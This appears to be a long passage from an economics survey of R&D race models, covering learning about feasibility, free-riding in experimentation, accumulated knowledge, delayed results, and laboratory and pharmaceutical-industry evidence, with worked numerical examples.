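Malueg and Tsutsui (1997), in *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning*, find that firms that can vary their investment reduce it as failures accumulate, and may eventually leave the race. At a given level of confidence that the project can succeed, a firm tends to work harder when it has more rivals. But more rivals also produce more failures, so confidence falls faster, and a firm in a crowded race may soon be working less than a firm in a small one.

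In Hussain's *A R&D Race with Dual Uncertainties*, a firm's speed equals the probability it currently assigns to the project being feasible, multiplied by the speed it would choose if it were certain of this. The table applies this formula to the race with costs of p²/2, a prize of 1 and no discounting.

| Years without success | Belief, two firms | Speed of each of two firms | Belief, five firms | Speed of each of five firms |
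|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 0.53 | 80% | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 71% | 0.47 | 49% | 0.44 |
| 1 | 61% | 0.41 | 29% | 0.26 |
| 3 | 32% | 0.21 | 9% | 0.08 |

Each of the five firms starts out working faster than a firm with one rival, but after about five months it works more slowly. None of the five ever quits, because very slow work costs almost nothing. If there were a fixed running cost, a firm would stop when qW fell below a, the minimal average cost of a breakthrough.

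Hussain gives the example of cold fusion. In 1989, two University of Utah scientists announced that they had produced energy by fusion at room temperature. Many laboratories rushed to repeat the experiment, most failed, and research shrank to a low but steady level. Effort can also level off in Hussain's model, but only because, like Reinganum, he discounts research costs and not the prize. If he discounted both equally, effort would fall to zero.

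### When a rival's success is good news

In staged races with a known arrival rate, a rival's completing a stage can only hurt a firm. Choi (1991), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, points out that when there is doubt about the project, the rival's success also encourages the firm, because it suggests the project may be easier than the firm feared. Choi sums this up as "If you can do that, why not me?" According to Hussain, a follower in Choi's model may speed up where one in Fudenberg and colleagues' model would drop out.

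*Experimentation in Dynamic R&D Competition* (Dosis and Muthoo, 2019) studies a two-stage race in which one success proves that both stages are feasible. Firms don't discount the future and may stop and restart freely. The model uses discrete periods, but the example's figures apply directly if the periods are very short.

With a prize of 10, a firm's position is worth 3.5 when both firms need one more breakthrough, and 5.25 when the firm leads and the follower keeps working. Before either firm has succeeded, a year of work is worth an expected 5.25q to a firm, where q is the probability that the project is feasible. After the rival succeeds, the follower knows that the project is feasible, and a year of work is worth 3.5 to it. The rival's success therefore makes the follower's work more valuable if q was below two-thirds.

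The follower stays if the prize is at least 3c/λ, which is 9 here. The leader's place is worth W − c/λ if the follower quits and three-quarters of that if it stays. Dosis and Muthoo show that a smaller prize can therefore lead to more research. With a prize of 8.9, the follower quits, so the leader's place is worth 5.9, and firms search for the first breakthrough until their belief falls to 51 percent. With a prize of 10, the follower stays, so the leader's place is worth only 5.25, and firms stop searching at 57 percent. From an initial belief of 80 percent, the chance that the product is ever finished is 59 percent with the smaller prize and 53 percent with the larger one.

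If the larger prize equals the product's full social value, a planner would continue until the belief that the project can succeed fell to 43 percent. The firms stop too early because neither counts what the follower would gain from its discovery. They may also slow down before they stop, since each would like the other to pay for the research that shows whether the project can succeed.

A firm that has given up may also return to the race. Choi rules this out in his model but mentions that a firm could drop out after a long run of failures and re-enter when its remaining rival makes an intermediate discovery. Dosis and Muthoo use superconductivity as an example of how a rival's discovery can encourage other researchers. In 1986 Bednorz and Müller reported a ceramic that superconducted at 35 kelvin, a temperature physicists had thought out of reach. By 1987 another team had reached about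 90 kelvin, and hundreds of scientists joined the search.

### When everyone shares in a success

Players have the strongest incentive to let others do the work when one player's success does not harm the rest. Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005) analyse this case in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*. One of their examples is a group of health authorities that must each decide how many patients to give a new drug instead of an established one. Each sees the others' results, and if the drug works for one, all of them can use it.

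Suppose there are two authorities. The established drug brings each of them a benefit of 3 a year. The new one, if it is any good, brings successes worth 10 each at a rate of 1 a year, and otherwise it does nothing. The discount rate is 10 percent. Trying the new drug then costs an authority 3 − 10q a year in lost benefits. In return, at rate q, it gets a success that proves the drug works and adds 7 a year from then on, worth 70 in total. A lone authority should stop when

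70q = 3 − 10q

or at a belief of 3.75 percent. This is far below the 30 percent cutoff in the race for a single prize, because a success here brings a permanent improvement. Two authorities acting as partners would count the gain to both, 140q, and continue to 2 percent. Starting from 80 percent, both would use the new drug exclusively for up to 2.64 years.

Two independent authorities don't do this. Keller and colleagues prove that every equilibrium in which strategies depend only on the common belief involves too little experimentation. Only one of these equilibria is symmetric. In it, both authorities in the example use only the new drug until the belief falls to 21 percent, after 1.36 years. Each then gives the drug to only some patients, a share just small enough that the other is willing to do the same. After about three years the belief is 10 percent and the share is down to 11 percent.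 Experimentation keeps dwindling as the belief approaches 3.75 percent, so the two authorities together never experiment more in total than one would alone.

The authorities can do better by taking turns. In one equilibrium, both try the new drug for 1.35 years. If nothing has happened, the first goes back to the old drug while the second continues alone for five or six weeks. They then swap roles, and the first experiments alone for up to 22 months before both give up. The first authority works, pauses and resumes, although its costs and the drug's true arrival rate have not changed. It can pause and still learn because the other authority's experiments are just as informative as its own.

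Keller and colleagues show that one player doing all the solitary work can't be an equilibrium. The player due for the long free ride has the more valuable position, which makes it more willing to experiment. It would therefore start working before its free ride began, and the other player would then prefer to rest.

If the players swap a finite number of times, they experiment only as much in total as one player would alone, because whoever has the last turn has no reason to go further. Sharing that work more evenly speeds it up. If they swap infinitely often, in shorter and shorter turns, there is no last turn, and the total can come close to the efficient amount, though the work still takes longer than it should. Both keep working because a player who skips a turn leaves the common belief too high for the other to begin the next one.

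A contract might also solve the problem. *Sharing Credit for Joint Research* (2023) shows that knowing which researcher made the breakthrough is enough, even without knowing how hard each one worked.

Firms competing for a prize don't need to take turns. *Do Stronger Patents Lead to Faster Innovation?* (Das and Klein, 2020) studies two firms that choose between an established method with a known arrival rate and a new one that is either faster or useless. In the only equilibrium, each firm follows a simple cutoff. If the firms are equally good at using the new method, both drop it when its expected arrival rate falls to that of the old one, which also minimises the expected wait for a breakthrough. If one firm is better at it and patents are strong, the weaker firm persists for too long. Its failures discourage the stronger firm, which then returns to the established method sooner. An intermediate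 level of patent protection gives the shortest expected wait.

### What a rival's exit reveals

Competitors usually know things about a project that they don't tell each other. In Moscarini and Squintani's model, two firms race for a prize that goes entirely to the winner. The arrival rate is the same for both firms but unknown, and each firm receives a private signal about it before the start. Each can see whether the other is still in the race, and a firm that quits can't return.

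The signal has the same mathematical form as the time a firm needs for a trial breakthrough, so a shorter time suggests a higher arrival rate. Suppose the prize is 10, work costs 3 a year, and before any trials the firms think the arrival rate is exponentially distributed with a mean of 1 a year. Firm A's trial took six months.

| Time firm B's trial took | B quits after | A quits after | Both would quit after, if they shared their results |
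|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1.75 years | 2.75 years | 2.25 years |
| 1 year | 3.77 years | 3.77 years | 3.75 years |

While B stays in the race, A can infer only that B's trial was not too bad. When B quits, A can work out exactly how long the trial took, and the answer is always worse than A had assumed. In the second case, A had planned to continue until 4.13 years but leaves immediately, regretting that it stayed so long. Moscarini and Squintani call this a survivor's curse. A rival's exit improves a firm's chance of winning, but it can be such bad news about the project that the firm quits too. If the rival never enters, the other firm gives up at once.

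In the first case, the results are so far apart that A carries on. The firms plan the same total work as they would if they shared their results, but A does the last year of it alone, which takes longer. In the second case, both work slightly too long. Moscarini and Squintani show that if society is impatient enough, the postponed work matters more on average, and there is too little research. They note that without private signals, the firms in Choi's version would quit together at the efficient time.

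### Contests that hide results

An organiser who wants a breakthrough may want to hide one contestant's failures from another. Halac and colleagues consider an organiser with a fixed prize who benefits only from the first success. If the project were certainly feasible, an optimal policy would be to announce every success immediately and give the first winner the whole prize. If feasibility is uncertain, this policy has a drawback, because contestants who hear no announcement know that the others have failed so far.

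Hiding the results doesn't help if the first winner still takes everything, because contestants fear that the prize has already gone and quit earlier. Sharing the prize doesn't help if successes are public, because it changes incentives only after the organiser has what it wants. Doing both can help. The table uses the same figures as before, with an initial belief of 0.8.

| Contest between two players | Each stops, if unsuccessful, after | Chance of at least one success |
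|---|---|---|
| Successes announced, first takes all | 1.12 years | 71% |
| Successes hidden, first takes all | 0.77 years | 63% |
| Successes hidden, all winners share equally | 1.44 years | 76% |

To see why the last contest does best, consider a player who has failed for 1.12 years. If the rival has failed too, the player is exactly indifferent about continuing, as in the public contest. If the rival has succeeded, the project is feasible and another success earns half the prize, so work is worthwhile if

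λW/2 > c

Here λW/2 is 5 and c is 3. The player doesn't know which case applies, but by continuing loses nothing in the first and gains in the second. With two players, Halac and colleagues prove that the hidden contest with equal shares beats the public one exactly when this condition holds. With N players, λW/N ≥ c is sufficient. In intermediate cases, the best contest may begin as a public race and switch partway through to hidden results and shared prizes.

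A successful player could spoil the scheme by proving its success to the rival. In the example, no player would want to do this, because the rival would learn that the project is feasible and work for longer, making the players more likely to have to share the prize.

Gaining the extra four percentage points raises the players' combined expected cost from 3.5 to 5.4, because they keep working after a rival has already succeeded. Society gains from the hidden contest only if the breakthrough is worth more than about 4.7 times the prize. Halac and colleagues suggest that medical innovations and scientific discoveries may often be worth far more than the prize an organiser can offer.

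### Going back to an abandoned approach

In the models so far, a researcher whose project fails has only one thing to doubt. In practice, a researcher who fails may have chosen a bad approach to a solvable problem, or a good approach to a very hard one. Nicholas Wu's *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* studies this ambiguity in a model with one researcher and no rivals.

The researcher can pay a fixed cost at any time to think of a new approach. Each approach is valid with the same probability, independently of the others. Work on a valid approach produces a breakthrough at a constant rate, which is higher if the problem is easy, and work on a flawed one produces nothing. Work is free, but the researcher has limited time to divide among the approaches.

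If the difficulty is known, the researcher gives each approach the same amount of time, then moves on to a new one and never returns. Work on one approach gives no information about another, so while the researcher tries the second approach, the first stays exactly as promising as it was when set aside. Once the second has had the same amount of time, the two are equally promising, and the researcher faces the same choice as before between continuing and paying for a new approach. Since a new approach was worth its cost then, the researcher pays for another.

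If the difficulty is unknown, failure on the second approach is also evidence that the problem is hard. That partly excuses the first approach, which may have failed only because success takes a long time. In Wu's worked example, a new approach is valid with probability 75 percent, a valid one succeeds at a rate of 2 a year if the problem is easy and 1 if it is hard, and the two cases are equally likely at the start. The researcher works on the first approach for 1.06 years and then on the second for the same time. These are the beliefs at each switch:

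| | When the first approach is set aside | When the second has had equal time |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the problem is hard | 60% | 69% |
| Chance that the first approach is valid | 41% | 43% |
| Expected arrival rate on the first approach | 0.518 | 0.516 |
| Expected arrival rate on a new approach | 1.05 | 0.98 |

The first approach is now more likely to be valid, but success on it would probably take longer, so its expected arrival rate hardly changes. The appeal of a new approach falls much more, so it is no longer worth its cost. The researcher resumes work on the first approach and splits time equally between it and the second. After another seven weeks or so without success, both look unpromising enough to justify paying for a third. The pattern then repeats, with each approach getting more time before the researcher looks for another.

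A researcher who follows this plan may never stop trying new approaches. After a very long run of failures, the most likely explanation is that all the approaches so far were flawed, and failures with flawed approaches are not evidence that the problem is hard. The researcher's estimate of the probability that the problem is hard therefore moves back towards its initial level, at which a new approach was worth its cost. This requires that even a hard problem can eventually be solved. If a hard problem is impossible, the researcher comes up with only a limited number of approaches and then keeps working on those, since further work is free.

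## When past effort still counts

A laboratory that has failed for five years has usually gained trained staff and a record of what doesn't work. Doraszelski objects that memoryless models give this knowledge no value within a stage, so they can't explain why a firm that has fallen behind would try to catch up. In one of his examples, the chip company Transmeta unveiled a low-power processor in 2000, and Intel promised to match its power consumption the following year and regain the lead a year or two later.

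### A stock of knowledge

In Doraszelski's race, two firms compete for a single breakthrough. A firm's effort u adds to its stock of knowledge z, which shrinks at rate δ as staff leave and forget:

dz/dt = u − δz

The firm's arrival rate h has one term for current effort and one for knowledge:

h = λu + γz^ψ

Here λ is the arrival rate that one unit of current effort produces, and γ measures the contribution of past effort. The exponent ψ sets the returns to knowledge. Each unit of knowledge adds the same amount to the arrival rate if ψ is 1, and more than the one before if ψ is above 1.

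Suppose λ, γ and ψ are all 1, δ is 0.2 a year, and a laboratory works steadily at u = 0.1. Its arrival rate is 0.10 a year at the start and 0.42 after five years, and would level off at 0.60 if the work continued. If the laboratory closes for the sixth year, its arrival rate drops to 0.32 and then slowly declines. It still has a 25 percent chance of a breakthrough during that year, compared with 35 percent if it had kept working and zero if it had closed in a memoryless race.

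### Two reasons to work

As before, W is the winner's prize and L the loser's payoff. The value V of a firm's place in the race now depends on both stocks of knowledge. Let v₁ be the amount by which V rises with an extra unit of the firm's own knowledge, and v₂ the change in V with an extra unit of its rival's. The value equation is then

rV = −c(u₁) + h₁(W − V) + h₂(L − V) + v₁(u₁ − δz₁) + v₂(u₂ − δz₂)

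The last two terms are new. They give the change in the value of the firm's place as the two stocks grow or shrink. The firm's best effort satisfies

c′(u₁) = λ(W − V) + v₁

The first term on the right is the familiar gain from an immediate breakthrough. The second is the value of knowledge that may produce a breakthrough later. If γ is zero, knowledge is useless, v₁ and v₂ are zero, and both firms work at a constant speed until one wins. If also λ = 1 and L = 0, the model is the race for a single breakthrough described earlier.

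### Why the leader may ease off

The race is easy to solve if each firm's knowledge is fixed and gives it a constant extra arrival rate k, whether it works or not. Effort then doesn't affect knowledge, so only the first motive remains. With c(u) = u²/2, W = 1, L = 0 and r = 0.1, as in the earlier examples, a firm with no rival works at 0.36 if k is 0 but only at 0.15 if k is 0.5. With the higher k, the discovery will probably come soon anyway, so the firm gains less by working to speed it up.

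The table gives the results for two rivals, A and B.

| Extra arrival rate from knowledge (A, B) | A's effort | B's effort | A's chance of winning | Combined spending per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 50% | 0.48 |
| 0.25, 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 50% | 0.40 |
| 0.5, 0 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 58% | 0.42 |

In the last row, the follower works harder than the leader, the reverse of the ranking in Grossman and Shapiro's two-stage race. In their race, the leader's next breakthrough wins the prize, while the follower's only ties the race. Here either firm wins the whole prize with its next breakthrough, but the leader gains less from winning because its position in the race was already worth more.

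The firms also spend slightly more in total when one has all the knowledge than when it is split equally between them.

Doraszelski finds the same patterns in his full model when the arrival rate is linear in knowledge. A firm tends to reduce its effort as its knowledge grows, which he calls the pure knowledge effect. The second motive for effort eventually weakens too, because V can't rise above W however much the firm knows.

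In one of his simulations, the leader starts with one and a half times the knowledge that both firms would have in the long run, and the follower starts with none. The follower spends more than the leader throughout, and the gap in knowledge narrows. But the leader still wins about 72 percent of the time, which is why it can spend less.

A leader that is far enough ahead may let its knowledge shrink for a while, then build it up again once the follower is closer. It never stops work completely, because the first bit of effort costs almost nothing under Doraszelski's cost function. He leaves out fixed running costs, which could make the leader pause.

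A firm that knows little slows down as its rival learns more, but one that knows enough speeds up, because the race will probably end soon and it won't have to pay for the extra effort for long. In the simulations, however, the effect of a firm's own knowledge outweighs its response to its rival's.

### What the computations establish

The full model has no known general closed-form solution. In the staged races, a firm can be in only a few situations, each with its own equation. Here its position depends on two continuously changing stocks, and the value equation links V to its slopes at every combination of them. Doraszelski therefore approximates V with a polynomial, choosing the coefficients so that the equation holds exactly at selected points. He then checks the error at other points. In his five main examples, the error scaled by the interest rate is less than a millionth of the prize.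 Unlike Judd's method, his also works when the prize is large.

To see how far the findings generalise, he solved the race for 1,458 parameter combinations. Half have an arrival rate that is linear in knowledge, and half have increasing returns with ψ = 2.

| Finding | Linear | Increasing returns |
|---|---|---|
| The follower always works harder than the leader | All cases | 13% of cases |
| The gap in knowledge always closes | All cases | 68% of cases |
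| For a given total of knowledge, combined spending is highest when the firms are | Unequal, in all cases | Equal, in 74% of cases |

With increasing returns, more knowledge at first makes further knowledge more valuable, so the leader may work harder early in the race. The follower usually starts to work harder only once it has built up enough knowledge of its own.

"All cases" means all the cases he kept. He dropped 3 percent because the approximation was poor, and less than another 1 percent because they contradicted some of the findings. He attributes those contradictions to numerical errors, which is plausible, but this kind of search can't replace a proof. The evidence for diminishing returns, with ψ below 1, comes from a single example. He also looks only for equilibria in which the two firms follow the same strategy, and his evidence that there is only one such equilibrium is numerical.

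A more serious limitation is that the arrival rate is the sum of a term for current effort and a term for accumulated knowledge, so a firm with enough knowledge can stop working and still expect to win. An anonymous referee compared this to earning a PhD and then making great discoveries from the couch. Doraszelski suggests that the leader might have more reason to work if knowledge helped only in combination with current effort.

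In the simplified race, if A's knowledge makes each unit of its effort 50 percent more productive, instead of adding a fixed amount to its arrival rate, A works at 0.86 and B at 0.78. Whether the follower works harder therefore depends on whether knowledge replaces current effort or makes it more productive.

Other models in which past effort counts also reach different conclusions. In the first model of Fudenberg and colleagues, a follower quits however small its disadvantage. But firms in that model can't change their speed, and the two would lose money if both stayed. In Doraszelski's model, the follower can work harder to catch up and can always stay in the race cheaply. In Liu's contest, a follower also gives up if it falls too far behind.

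*Dynamic investment strategies and leadership in product innovation* (Dawid, Keoula and colleagues, 2023) keeps Doraszelski's arrival rate but lets the value of winning depend on the market. Two manufacturers sell an established product and try to develop a new one that would take sales from it. The firm with more knowledge works harder only if it has a substantially smaller share of the old market, and so less to lose from the new product. The paper illustrates this with Apple and Samsung, which each had less than 4 percent of the laptop market when they introduced tablets in 2010. Hewlett-Packard and Dell, with 18 and 12 percent, did not successfully enter the tablet market until 2013.

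In this version, a firm also works less as its rival's knowledge grows, because a knowledgeable rival will soon bring out the new product too. *Dynamic R&D Competition with Memory* (Dockner, Feichtinger and Mehlmann, 1993) presents an earlier model in which competition makes each firm spend more, as it does in the memoryless race.

### When results arrive late

Past effort can also count without any learning. Doraszelski gives the example of a laboratory growing bacterial cultures. Let u be the rate at which it starts new cultures and z the number still growing. If each culture produces its result at rate δ, the equation for z is the same as before, and current effort has no immediate effect on the arrival rate (λ = 0). Even if the laboratory starts no more cultures, it can still make the discovery from those already growing.

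Klein, Marlats and Ménager (2026), in *Racing with a rearview mirror*, study a race in which nobody knows whether the project is feasible. Investors arrive one after another, and each decides once what share k of a unit budget to invest. If the project is feasible, the investment succeeds with a probability proportional to k. Everyone sees all past investments and learns the outcome of each after the same fixed delay, Δ. The first success wins the whole prize.

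An investor therefore faces two risks. The project may be impossible, or an earlier investment whose result is still to come may already have won. If q is the current belief in feasibility and K is the total investment made during the last Δ years, the probability that the project is feasible and no earlier investment wins is

m = q exp(−λK)

where λ is again the arrival rate from full investment in a feasible project. An investor puts in the whole budget if m exceeds c exp(rΔ)/(λW) and nothing if m is below it. This is the cutoff belief from the previous section, raised because the prize arrives later.

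In the earlier example, W = 10, c = 3, λ = 1, there is no discounting, the initial belief is 0.8 and the cutoff is 0.3. Without a lag, everyone invests fully for 2.23 years, and then investment stops for good. With a two-year lag, the first investors also invest fully, but pending results accumulate and m falls to 0.3 after 0.98 years. Investment then stops until the first results come in.

| Years since the start | Share of budget invested |
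|---|---|
| 0 to 0.98 | 100% |
| 0.98 to 2 | 0 |
| 2 to 2.98 | 80%, falling to 60% |
| 2.98 to 4 | 0 |
| 4 to 4.98 | 48%, falling to 26% |

The waves continue indefinitely, each smaller than the last. To see why investment resumes, consider what happens when an old investment turns out to have failed. The failure removes a competitor, which raises m, but it also makes the project look less promising, which lowers m. The first effect is stronger. Klein and colleagues show that m stays at the cutoff if

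k(t) = q(t) × k(t − Δ)

Each investor therefore invests the fraction q of what the investor Δ years earlier invested. If the earlier investor invested nothing, the later one also invests nothing, so the first break keeps repeating.

Doubt about the project makes the waves shrink, but it doesn't cause the breaks. If the project were certain to be feasible, q would stay at 1. In the example, the rivals would then alternate between 1.2 years of full investment and 0.8-year breaks until one of them succeeded.

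In this example, breaks occur only if the lag is longer than 0.98 years. With a six-month lag, investors invest the full budget for 1.91 years, then drop to 49 percent of it and keep reducing investment without taking a break. If nobody succeeds and there is no discounting, total investment is the same with or without a lag.

Each of these investors invests only once, so the pause is in investment across the whole field and doesn't come from investors waiting for their own results. Klein and colleagues also analyse a version in which investors can choose when to invest and simultaneous winners share the prize. If the lag is long enough, investment comes in bursts exactly one lag apart, because nobody wants to compete with results that are already on the way. With a two-year lag and a discount rate of 10 percent, the example has two bursts, the first about fifteen times as large as the second.

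They find that investors who don't know the exact lag may also take breaks, but only finitely many. With convex costs, investment never stops completely, but it can still fall and rise again if the lag is neither too short nor too long.

A single agency that financed all the research and received the prize would invest the same total as independent investors and, without a lag, would spread it over time in the same way. With any positive lag, the agency's spending would rise and fall, because it could wait for results before paying for more attempts. Independent investors would then invest too much early on, since each has only one chance.

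### The case for leaving memory out

The strongest practical argument for the memoryless model is that people can solve it and understand why the answer holds. A firm's chance of being first is its share of the total speed. *Tournaments with a Standard* (2024) models a patent race in which a firm's completion date depends on its effort and a random shock, and shows that this formula depends on the shock's distribution. Other distributions produce different formulas and a different optimal deadline, and may make it best to award more than one prize. Some conclusions are less sensitive to the distribution, such as Whitmeyer's finding that rivals work too fast when the prize equals the discovery's social value.

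Stages can partly replace accumulated knowledge, because they make a project's arrival rate rise with time for anyone who can't see them. With enough stages, the completion date can be almost predictable. For example, if a project has 25 equal stages, each completed at the same constant rate, the standard deviation of its duration is only a fifth of the average. But replacing knowledge with stages can change which firm works harder, because completing a stage makes a firm's next breakthrough more valuable, whereas accumulated knowledge in Doraszelski's model makes the same breakthrough more likely.

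The assumption fits best when research consists of many separate trials that reveal little about one another. A chemist who has tested a thousand compounds from a library of a million has barely changed the odds that the next one will work.

However, people may learn even across repeated attempts that look separate. In *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2019) examined 776,721 applications for research grants from the US National Institutes of Health. Within a run of failures, the second-to-last application scored better on average than the first, so later applications were not just fresh draws from the same distribution. Yet runs of failures were longer than a constant chance of success would predict, whereas they should have been shorter if everyone learned. Yin and colleagues explain this with a model in which some people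 build on earlier attempts and others keep starting over. Differences in ability could also produce long runs, even if each person's chance of success never changed.

Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, found a similar pattern in 6.8 million attempts to improve on the best result so far, in fields from superconductors to data-science competitions. The more attempts had passed since the last record, the more additional attempts it took on average to set the next one. This contradicts a constant success rate, and it is the opposite of what we would see if failed attempts steadily raised the chance of success. Some of the correlation may come from combining easy and hard tasks. Each new record also raises the standard for the next, whereas the discovery in a patent race is fixed.

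Successes, by contrast, seemed to help later attempts. In a series of programming competitions, participants set about 2.3 times as many records when they could see the best solution as when they couldn't. This is closer to a staged race, where only a breakthrough changes what comes next, except that the arrival rate would have to start high in each stage and then decline.

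## What experiments and industry data show

The grant applications and programming contests described above provide evidence on whether success arrives at a constant rate, but little on how rivals respond to each other. Models of staged races predict that a leader works harder than its follower, that both work hardest when they are level near the end, and that a follower who is far behind does very little or gives up.

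In a laboratory, the experimenter decides how effort turns into success. An experiment can therefore test whether people play the equilibrium, but not whether real research has a constant arrival rate. Industry data could test both, but most industry studies test only whether firms respond to their rivals at all.

### Races with random success

Zizzo (2002) tested Harris and Vickers's model of a multi-stage race in *Racing with uncertainty: A patent race experiment*. Kassab and Xie (2025) point out in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* that, as in the model, investment in his experiment did not guarantee progress.

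Players who were level with their rivals invested more when they were nearer the end, as the model predicts. But investment also tended to rise with progress in general, so they may not have been responding to a level rival. Leaders did not invest more than followers, except perhaps followers who were far behind. The race also did not approach a monopoly as the gap widened. Zizzo concludes that the evidence gives the theory only limited support.

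The lack of a difference in effort between leaders and followers is the most awkward result for the theory, because Grossman and Shapiro proved that leaders work harder under any convex cost function. However, players may lose little money by departing from this prediction. In the running example of the two-stage race, a follower who matched the leader's speed until the next breakthrough would reduce the value of its position from 0.055 to 0.031, a loss of 24 cents with a $10 prize. A player who worked only at the follower's usual speed when the two were level in the final stage would lose 96 cents. Players who are careless or like to compete should therefore stray furthest from the theory when they are behind.

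Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2008), in *Understanding Perpetual R and D Races*, build this kind of error into the theory. Success is also random in their races, but there are several prizes and no fixed end. In equilibrium, small changes in the parameters determine whether the players keep competing or one becomes entrenched as leader. In the experiment, players were far less sensitive to these changes, and in most treatments one became entrenched.

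Investment was highest when the rivals were close, as the theory predicts, but concern about the rival explains little of this peak. Breitmoser and colleagues find that a quantal response model explains most of their results. In this model, players choose better options more often than worse ones and expect their rivals to do the same. The experiment therefore favours a noisy version of Markov perfect equilibrium over the exact one.

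*The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* (Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues, 2014) also reports an experiment close to a Poisson race, because spending sets the probability of success in each period. The experiment varied how strongly firms compete in the product market. According to Kassab and Xie, stronger competition made firms that were level with their rivals invest more and firms that had fallen behind invest less. Its benchmark is a growth model in which firms innovate step by step, so the result supports the general idea that close rivals push each other to invest more, but doesn't test the equilibrium of a race to a fixed goal.

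### A race without luck

In Kassab and Xie's own experiment, progress does not depend on chance. The experiment builds on the race with certain progress and simultaneous moves, in which a follower two steps behind quits, according to Fudenberg and colleagues. In each round, a player can take no step, one step at a cost of 0.2 or two steps at a cost of 0.8. If both players invest, each also gains an extra step from the other's research. The first to reach 16 steps wins a prize of 20, worth five Canadian dollars, and the players share it if they tie.

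The 94 participants played ten races each, against randomly chosen opponents. Some races started at or near zero, and others started with at least eight steps complete. In both groups of races, the players started level, two steps apart or four steps apart. In equilibrium, level players both take two steps per round. If the gap is at least two steps, the leader takes one step per round and the follower takes none.

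| Position at the start of a round | Equilibrium effort | Average effort, long races | Average effort, short races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 2 | 1.65 | 1.76 |
| Ahead | 1, if at least two steps ahead | 1.47 | 1.54 |
| Behind | 0, if at least two steps behind | 0.84 | 0.96 |

The order was as predicted, and players who started ahead won about 95 percent of the time. But followers kept investing when most of them should have given up, and leaders invested more than they needed to. Some of this investment came at one-step gaps, where both players randomise in equilibrium. Mistakes also cost little, since a follower who took one hopeless step lost only five cents.

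In theory, all 94 races with a level start should have ended in a shared prize, but players shared the prize in only 50 of the 470 races overall. Players came closer to equilibrium with practice. In sessions that began with the long races, 57 percent of the players in long races with a level start won or shared the prize, compared with 91 percent in the short races that followed.

Followers also learned to give up. In the sessions that began with short races, their average effort fell from 0.97 in the first half to 0.59 in the second. In the other sessions it fell from 1.10 to 0.95.

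The distance to the finish should make no difference in this race, because only the gap between the players matters. Overall, players invested more in the short races, averaging 1.34 against 1.19 in the long ones. The difference appeared only after players had gained some experience. In the first half of the sessions, average effort was 1.35 in long races and 1.30 in short ones. In the second half, it was 1.03 in long races and 1.38 in short ones. Much of this later difference comes from followers, who had learned to give up in the long races.

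Kassab and Xie also report that players invested more after a round in which they had gained a step from their rival's research. They interpret this as an incentive effect. But players gained such a step only if they invested in that round, so the result may arise partly because people who invest in one round tend to invest in the next.

The experiment tests the equilibrium of a race in which progress is certain and every step is permanent. A follower can't hope for a lucky breakthrough, as it could in a Poisson race. Grossman and Shapiro's race predicts the same ranking of effort for different reasons, so the experiment's agreement with that ranking can't help us choose between the two models.

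In an earlier experiment by Silipo, which Kassab and Xie summarise, players in a similar race could choose whether to cooperate. Players who started level were more likely to cooperate at first, but they stopped as they neared the finish. Models of staged races also predict the fiercest competition near the finish.

### Showing players the score

Goel, Yan and Zeidel (2025), in *Feedback in Dynamic Contests*, tested in the laboratory whether seeing a rival's progress changes how much people invest. They had 180 students at NYU Abu Dhabi bid in two stages for a prize of 20 dirhams. Both players paid their bids, and the player with the higher total always won. This contest again had no random breakthroughs, and it had no finish line.

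Between the stages, players learned either their rival's exact bid, whether it was at least 5, whether it was at least 10, or only who was ahead. In the equilibria that Goel and colleagues study, the two players' bids add up to the value of the prize on average, whatever they learn. In the experiment, total bids were between 7 and 9 percent higher than that, and the type of feedback made no detectable difference. However, the experiment could not rule out a difference in total bids of up to about 7 percent of the prize between players who learned the exact bid and those who learned only who was ahead.

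The second-stage bids show more about how people react to a gap. In equilibrium, each player stops bidding with a probability equal to the gap divided by the prize, and money already spent does not affect this probability. The table applies Goel and colleagues' estimates to cases where the players had seen each other's exact bids.

| First-stage bids | Player | Chance of bidding nothing more, equilibrium | Chance of bidding nothing more, estimated |
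|---|---|---|---|
| 10 against 0 | Behind | 50% | 48% |
| 15 against 5 | Behind | 50% | 32% |
| 10 against 0 | Ahead | 50% | 15% |

A follower who had spent nothing gave up about as often as predicted. One who had already spent 5 was more reluctant to give up, although the gap was the same. Leaders seldom relied on their lead. Goel and colleagues suggest the sunk-cost fallacy, the tendency to continue because one has already spent money, as an explanation. Alternatively, people who bid high in the first stage may simply have been keener to win. If the fallacy is the cause, it is a problem for memoryless models, in which past spending should not affect a firm's decision to continue.

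Evidence from other contests doesn't settle whether feedback matters. Goel and colleagues cite two recent experimental studies of public leaderboards, one by Lemus and Marshall and one by Hudja, Roberson and Rosokha, that reached contrasting results.

### Drug discovery

Textbooks often illustrate R&D races with two drug companies competing for a patent. *Racing to Invest?* (Cockburn and Henderson, 1994) checked whether drug companies behave this way, using confidential data from five American and five European firms that together carried out about a quarter of the world's pharmaceutical research. The data cover 20 years and record spending on individual research programmes, such as the search for a particular type of blood-pressure drug. Cockburn describes the study in a chapter of *Risk and Return* (Office of Health Economics, 1999).

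Cockburn compares the simplest theory of racing to the Klondike gold rush. News of a discovery draws a crowd, so the theory predicts that rivals' spending will rise together. Each nugget found leaves fewer for the other diggers, so the theory also predicts that a rival's success will make a firm's own research less productive.

To test the first prediction, the researchers compared each firm's spending on a programme with its rivals' spending in the same area. They controlled for demand and for new scientific opportunities, identified partly from each year's 100 most cited life-science papers. Last year's spending explained almost all of this year's, and sales of related drugs had a small effect. The article describes the remaining correlation between rivals' spending as weak, but Cockburn's later account says there was none.

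A memoryless model predicts steady spending between breakthroughs, but we would also expect steady spending if laboratories are slow to hire and dismiss staff. The weak correlation between rivals' spending is hard to interpret too. As Cockburn points out, firms that fall far behind may give up, so that one firm's spending rises while another's stops.

In the two-stage race with a fixed running cost, the correlation between the two rivals' spending depends heavily on whether followers quit. Suppose an outsider observed many such races at random moments and counted a firm that had quit as spending nothing. The correlation would be 0.41 with a fixed cost of 0.03, where followers stay, and −0.45 with a fixed cost of 0.04, where they quit. An industry with both kinds of race could therefore show almost no correlation even if every firm was responding to its rival exactly as the theory predicts.

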